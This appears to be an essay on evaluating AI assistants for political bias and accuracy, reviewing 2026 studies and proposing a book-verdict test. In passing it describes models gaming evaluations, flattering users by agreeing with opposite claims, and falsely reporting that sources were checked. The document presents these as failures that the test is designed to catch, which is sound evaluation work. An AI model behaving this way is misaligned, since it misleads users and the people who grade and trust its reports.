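This is a good way to catch an assistant that writes three careful paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. But a model could invent the same number of statistics for both sides and still look even-handed. Two books judged by the same standard may also deserve very different verdicts.

A grader can also pass vague answers. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that when GPT-5 regraded a sample of 250 prompts, it sometimes accepted pairs of answers that merely called the issue complex and noted that people disagree. Claude marked the same pairs down. A grader as lenient as GPT-5 would have accepted the evasive answer about *Empire of AI*.

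Outside researchers have reused Anthropic's scoring rules. *Clash of Languages* (2026) finds that models' political neutrality shifts with the language of the prompt. It also measures whether a model hedges more when arguing against a position than for it. The hedging measure would be useful for testing verdicts on books, since an assistant could describe two equally good polemics accurately but attach twice as many warnings to one.

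OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) concentrates on how users word their questions. The company wrote about 500 questions, five for each of 100 topics, ranging from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI's models did well on neutral questions and worse on angry ones, especially angry liberal ones.

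The five faults don't include factual errors, and OpenAI left web search out of the test. Leaving out search is a serious gap for anyone interested in books, because an assistant can hardly check a new polemic without it. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT's answers show signs of political bias, but this figure is of little use to a reader of polemics because most people aren't asking about politics.

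Counting how often a model presents both sides can reward false balance. In a Washington Post test that Schaul (2026) describes in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93 percent of the time. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* points out that on some of the topics, the position classed as right-leaning conflicts with the scientific consensus. A model that always presented both sides would get a perfect score for balance, even on those topics.

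### What expert graders found in 2026

Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates AI models, tried to measure accuracy and slant together. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes how senior journalists, policy experts and former intelligence officials set the standards, and specialists then labelled sample answers. The company used those labels to build AI judges, which graded four models' answers to 3,135 prompts.

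| Model | Answers judged neutral | Answers with a false claim | Claims per answer | Source quality (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82% | 41% | 17.0 | 81.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 25% | 11.5 | 78.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75% | 9% | 13.9 | 74.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 70% | 43% | 19.0 | 73.7 |

Claude cited the best sources but made at least one false claim in 41 percent of its answers. News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) quotes a press statement in which Forum AI said that the most professional-looking answers were the most likely to contain buried errors. The models' averages only partly support this, since Grok had both the lowest score for sources and the most answers with errors.

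The length of an answer also affects these results. On average, 3.1 percent of the claims in a Gemini answer and 3.6 percent of those in a Grok answer were false, but Grok made many more claims per answer, so its answers were much more likely to include at least one false claim. If a test of book verdicts counted only how many answers contained an error, an assistant could improve its score by saying less.

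The most surprising result is that experts agreed much less on whether a claim was true than on whether an answer was neutral. Wilde and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as Cohen's kappa, and found 0.39 for truth and 0.72 for neutrality. One reason may be that the experts had a detailed flowchart for neutrality. When judging truth, they often differed over how strict to be. One disputed claim, of a kind common in polemics, was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem. Experts could reasonably disagree about whether the evidence covered most of them.

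For *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics*, Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues (2026) had specialists score eight free chatbots on 30 subjects in 15 countries, such as Indian caste and Spanish corruption. Grok came first, with an average of 4.59 out of 5, although it came last on every measure in NewsBench. The two studies used different chatbot versions, questions and scoring methods. Dragomir and colleagues averaged marks for neutrality, factuality, balance and tone, so half the score depended on how an answer sounded.

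Their experts' notes are more useful than the averages. The chatbots described Romania's health system accurately, including its low spending and staff shortage, but largely left out the hospital fires and corruption scandals that dominate the debate there. An assistant could likewise describe a polemic calmly and correctly but leave out what people are arguing about.

One more study comes close to testing whether an assistant can catch an author's mistake. In Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), Mirac Suzgun and James Zou asked four leading models multiple-choice questions about that day's news and added one false detail to some of them. The false details reduced the models' accuracy from 88–96 percent to 19–70 percent. Gemini 3 Pro detected 80 percent of the false details but answered only 55 percent of the questions correctly. Grok 4 detected 59 percent and answered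 70 percent correctly, often because its search turned up the right facts anyway. An assistant could likewise detect an error in a book and still give the wrong verdict, so a test has to score both error detection and the verdict.

### A proposal for a test

The design below is a proposal. Nobody has run it, and the numbers are only starting points.

The test would have two parts, because no single set of texts can test everything an assistant needs to do. The first would use published books, to see whether the assistant finds their critics, defenders and corrections. The second would use unpublished chapters, so that the assistant couldn't take its answer from memory or from a review.

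For the published books, the organisers would choose 12 pairs, each with one book from the left and one from the right on the same subject. The two books would be similar in length and age, and also in fame, since models have more information about famous books. For example, the organisers might pair *Sold Downstream* with a book that praises water privatisation. They want to know whether the assistant applies the same standard to both books, so the two need not be equally accurate.

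They would then pick 40 statements from each book, including those the thesis depends on, and give them to three specialists. One would broadly accept the author's theory, one would reject it and one would have no public position on it. Each specialist would label every statement as fact, framing or theory. For each statement labeled as fact, they would also decide whether it is true and name the document that settles it. They would answer again after reading one another's evidence, much as the panel on *The Anxious Generation* did.

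That comes to 2,880 first-round judgements (24 × 40 × 3), or 1,440 hours at half an hour each. A first version might have to use only four pairs.

For the unpublished part, the organisers would commission chapters from campaigners on both sides and collect every source the endnotes cite. Fact-checkers would correct each chapter, and someone else would plant ten errors in a copy. The errors should resemble those in real polemics, such as a number 1,000 times too high, a quotation attributed to the wrong person, an endnote whose source contradicts the sentence it's cited for, or a comparison that omits the year that weakens the argument. The assistant would get the faulty copy in some trials and the corrected one in others.

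Earlier tests have tried to limit how much assistants can rely on memory. NPR and NewsGuard, for example, used false stories that had first appeared in roughly the previous eight months. But an assistant with web search may still find a debunking of a recent story, which it couldn't do for an unpublished chapter.

Planted errors may be easier to spot than an author's own, since whoever plants them is trying to make a clear mistake. Authors who pay for fact-checking could donate their drafts and the checkers' corrections, which would give the organisers natural errors and an answer key.

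The chapters would have to stay secret. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) explains that Forum AI doesn't publish its test prompts because developers could train their models on them. Forum AI aims to keep about 65 percent of the prompts from one round to the next so that it can compare results, and it replaces the rest. Submitting a chapter to a company's model also gives the company a copy, so the organisers would need an agreement that it won't keep the text. Without one, they should use each chapter only once.

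### Labels, errors and false accusations

The simplest measure is how often the assistant's labels match the specialists', corrected for chance agreement with kappa. If 70 percent of the statements are facts, an assistant that labels everything a fact will be right 70 percent of the time but have a kappa of 0. The specialists' agreement with one another shows how high a kappa to expect from the assistant. If theirs is only 0.6, an assistant that reaches 0.58 is doing about as well as a specialist.

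Next comes the share of planted errors that the assistant finds. On its own this would reward an assistant that doubted everything, so the test must also count false accusations, meaning sound statements that the assistant calls wrong. Suppose two assistants check a chapter with 200 factual statements and ten planted errors:

| | Statements called wrong | Planted errors found | False accusations | Share of accusations that are right |
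|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 12 | 8 | 4 | 67% |
| Assistant B | 60 | 10 | 50 | 17% |

B finds every error, but a user who trusted it would discard 50 good statements. Most users would be better off with A.

A person should recheck each accusation before counting it as false, because the assistant may have found an error that the fact-checkers missed. For example, senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that Forum AI's judge had labeled false and experts had labeled true. They decided that the judge was right or had found a real ambiguity in 60 percent of cases.

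When an assistant criticizes a book's framing, the grader should also check the facts behind the criticism. For example, if the assistant writes that a chapter is misleading because it ignores a rebate, the grader should check whether the rebate existed and whether the chapter ignores it. *ReviewScore* (2025) applies a similar method to reviews of AI research papers, splitting a reviewer's criticism into its premises and rating whether each one is factually correct.

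### Scoring confidence

To test calibration, the organisers would ask the assistant how likely each factual statement is to be true, and then compute its Brier score. The score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what turned out to be the case, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Suppose an assistant gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, and the first two are true and the last two false:

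(0.9 − 1)² + (0.7 − 1)² + (0.6 − 0)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.50

0.50 ÷ 4 = 0.125

Lower scores are better, and a perfect score is 0. Most of this assistant's penalty comes from the false statement it gave 0.6. If it had given that statement 0.9, its score would have been about 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 it would get by answering 0.5 every time.

An assistant can get a good Brier score without being useful. If ten statements in 200 are false, an assistant that assigns every statement a 0.95 probability of being correct will score 0.0475 without identifying a single error. The results should therefore include how far each assistant beats that baseline. They should also include how often the statements it called "almost certainly correct" were correct, because users will see those words and not the probabilities.

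This method doesn't work for theories, because the Brier score needs an outcome of 1 or 0, and no document will ever provide one for "private owners always bleed a public service." Using the specialists' majority view as the outcome would teach the assistant to predict what specialists think, and a different panel might disagree. Value claims have no outcome to predict, so an assistant that gave a 70 percent probability to "nobody should profit from water" would be stating a preference as if it were a forecast.

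Some predictions that follow from a theory can be checked against outcomes, such as whether bills will rise more slowly in a city that takes its water company back into public ownership. The assistant can put a probability on those. For the rest of the theory, graders can ask whether the assistant stated it fairly, named its strongest rival and identified evidence that would distinguish the two. People who agree with the author should judge whether the theory was stated fairly. Anthropic uses the term Ideological Turing Test for a similar standard, in which each side would recognise and support the description of its own views.

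### Changing the name and the user's opinion

To test stability, the organisers would submit the same chapter several times and change only the author's name or the user's opinion. For example, they might attribute the chapter to a well-known socialist in one prompt and a conservative economist in another, or have one user say they love it and another say they hate it. The assistant's findings about the facts should stay the same.

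Models' verdicts also vary when the prompt stays the same, so testers should run each prompt several times. If an assistant changes its verdict on 2 of 40 statements on a rerun, and on about 7 when the author's name changes, the name probably accounts for most of those 7 changes. Testers should report results for each chapter separately, because opposite shifts can cancel out in an average.

Testing an assistant by swapping the opinion in the prompt won't catch every kind of slant. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes a pair of prompts, one claiming that voter ID laws protect democracy and the other that they threaten it. ChatGPT agreed with both claims, while Grok took the right-wing position both times. This test would catch ChatGPT's failure but miss Grok's, because Grok's position didn't change. The paired books and chapters are meant to catch a fixed slant, which would show up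 as more missed errors on one side or more false accusations on the other.

### Can readers use the answer?

An assistant could do well on all these measures and still write a verdict that nobody understands. The proposal therefore includes a trial with readers who share the author's politics and readers who don't.

All the readers would get the same chapter. The organisers would randomly give a third of them the assistant's verdict, a third a human specialist's verdict and the rest no verdict. They would then take the verdicts away and ask each reader to classify 12 statements from the chapter as established, wrong, disputed among specialists or a matter of values. Some should be statements the assistant said it hadn't checked, to test whether readers remember that. The organisers might also ask readers which figures they would be willing to put in a letter to the council.

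With 400 readers in each group, the trial could detect a moderate effect. If 70 percent of readers given the assistant's verdict sorted a statement correctly, compared with 60 percent of readers not given it, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference would run from about 3 to 17 percentage points.

The organisers should also ask whether the verdict seemed fair, because a verdict that strikes people as biased won't do them much good. They should treat this as a separate result, since even the evasive answer about *Empire of AI* would probably strike most people as fair. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford who also works with Forum AI, has evaluated models using people's impressions of slant. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, he and two colleagues found that users overwhelmingly saw some popular models as left-leaning, and that a small change could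 make many models seem more neutral.

### How the test could go wrong

People can't grade every answer from every new model, so models would have to do some of the grading. They grade poorly without an answer key. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested them on 4,530 answers about solar cells that the researchers could check against a database. When leading models graded without the correct answers, their agreement with the true marks fell to a kappa of 0.557. Giving them relevant passages barely helped. Some smaller models ranked highest the systems that had answered from memory and made things up.

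For facts, the grader should be given the specialists' findings and decide only whether the assistant's answer matches them. For framing and theory, it needs detailed written rules. Goldfarb and colleagues compared a judge built on experts' rules with two AI agents that wrote their own rules for rating sources. In identifying bad sources, the judge using experts' rules had an agreement score with experts of 0.79, compared with 0.03 and 0.30 for the agents. The gap is partly due to the set-up, since the agents weren't told what the experts counted as a bad source, but it is still a good reason to give the grader the experts' criteria.

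Model graders may also share the slant of the models they grade. In Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92 percent of the pairs and with another Claude model on 94 percent, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85 percent. This agreement is a sign of consistency, as Anthropic says, but two models with the same blind spot will also agree. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) deals with this by choosing graders partly for their different political leanings. *Polistemics* (2026), a test of answers about political parties' positions, uses a panel of model graders and requires at least three verdicts on every answer.

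A model should not grade its own answers. Campbell Brown, who runs Forum AI, complains in The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) that AI companies are "essentially grading their own homework". Her company's test has a similar problem. Its judge of factual claims ran partly on GPT-5.5, one of the four models tested, and rated GPT-5.5 by far the most accurate. The result may be correct, because the judge could search the web and Forum AI had compared the judge's decisions with those of experts. Regrading a sample with another company's model would help show whether the judge favored GPT-5.5.

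Disagreement among the specialists is harder to fix. Forum AI sends difficult cases to a larger group and, if necessary, takes a majority vote. Goldfarb and colleagues admit that a single final label hides ambiguity that may be meaningful, and they plan to preserve it in future. Tests using polemics should preserve it from the start. If specialists have seen the same documents and still disagree about a statement, the correct answer is "disputed", and the assistant should lose marks for calling the statement settled either way. The organisers should also score each assistant separately against the sympathetic specialists and the hostile ones. If the assistants rank differently on the two sets of scores, the organisers can't fairly name a winner.

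Developers will train their models to do well on any test that becomes popular, and the easiest way to look good on this one is to copy the form of a good answer. An assistant could learn to write three headings, "Facts", "Framing" and "Theory", and put a plausible sentence under each without opening any sources. Model graders might well give such an answer a high score. The marking scheme should therefore give no credit for headings, and the test should include some questions that are better answered without them. For example, two sentences are enough for a user who asks only whether the 41 percent figure is right.

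The planted errors offer some protection, because an assistant can't find a misquotation just by formatting its answer well. The organisers could add more by removing a few of each chapter's cited documents from the folder and making sure they aren't available online. The assistant should then report that it couldn't check those notes. If it writes that the notes support the author's claims, the organisers will know it made up the check.
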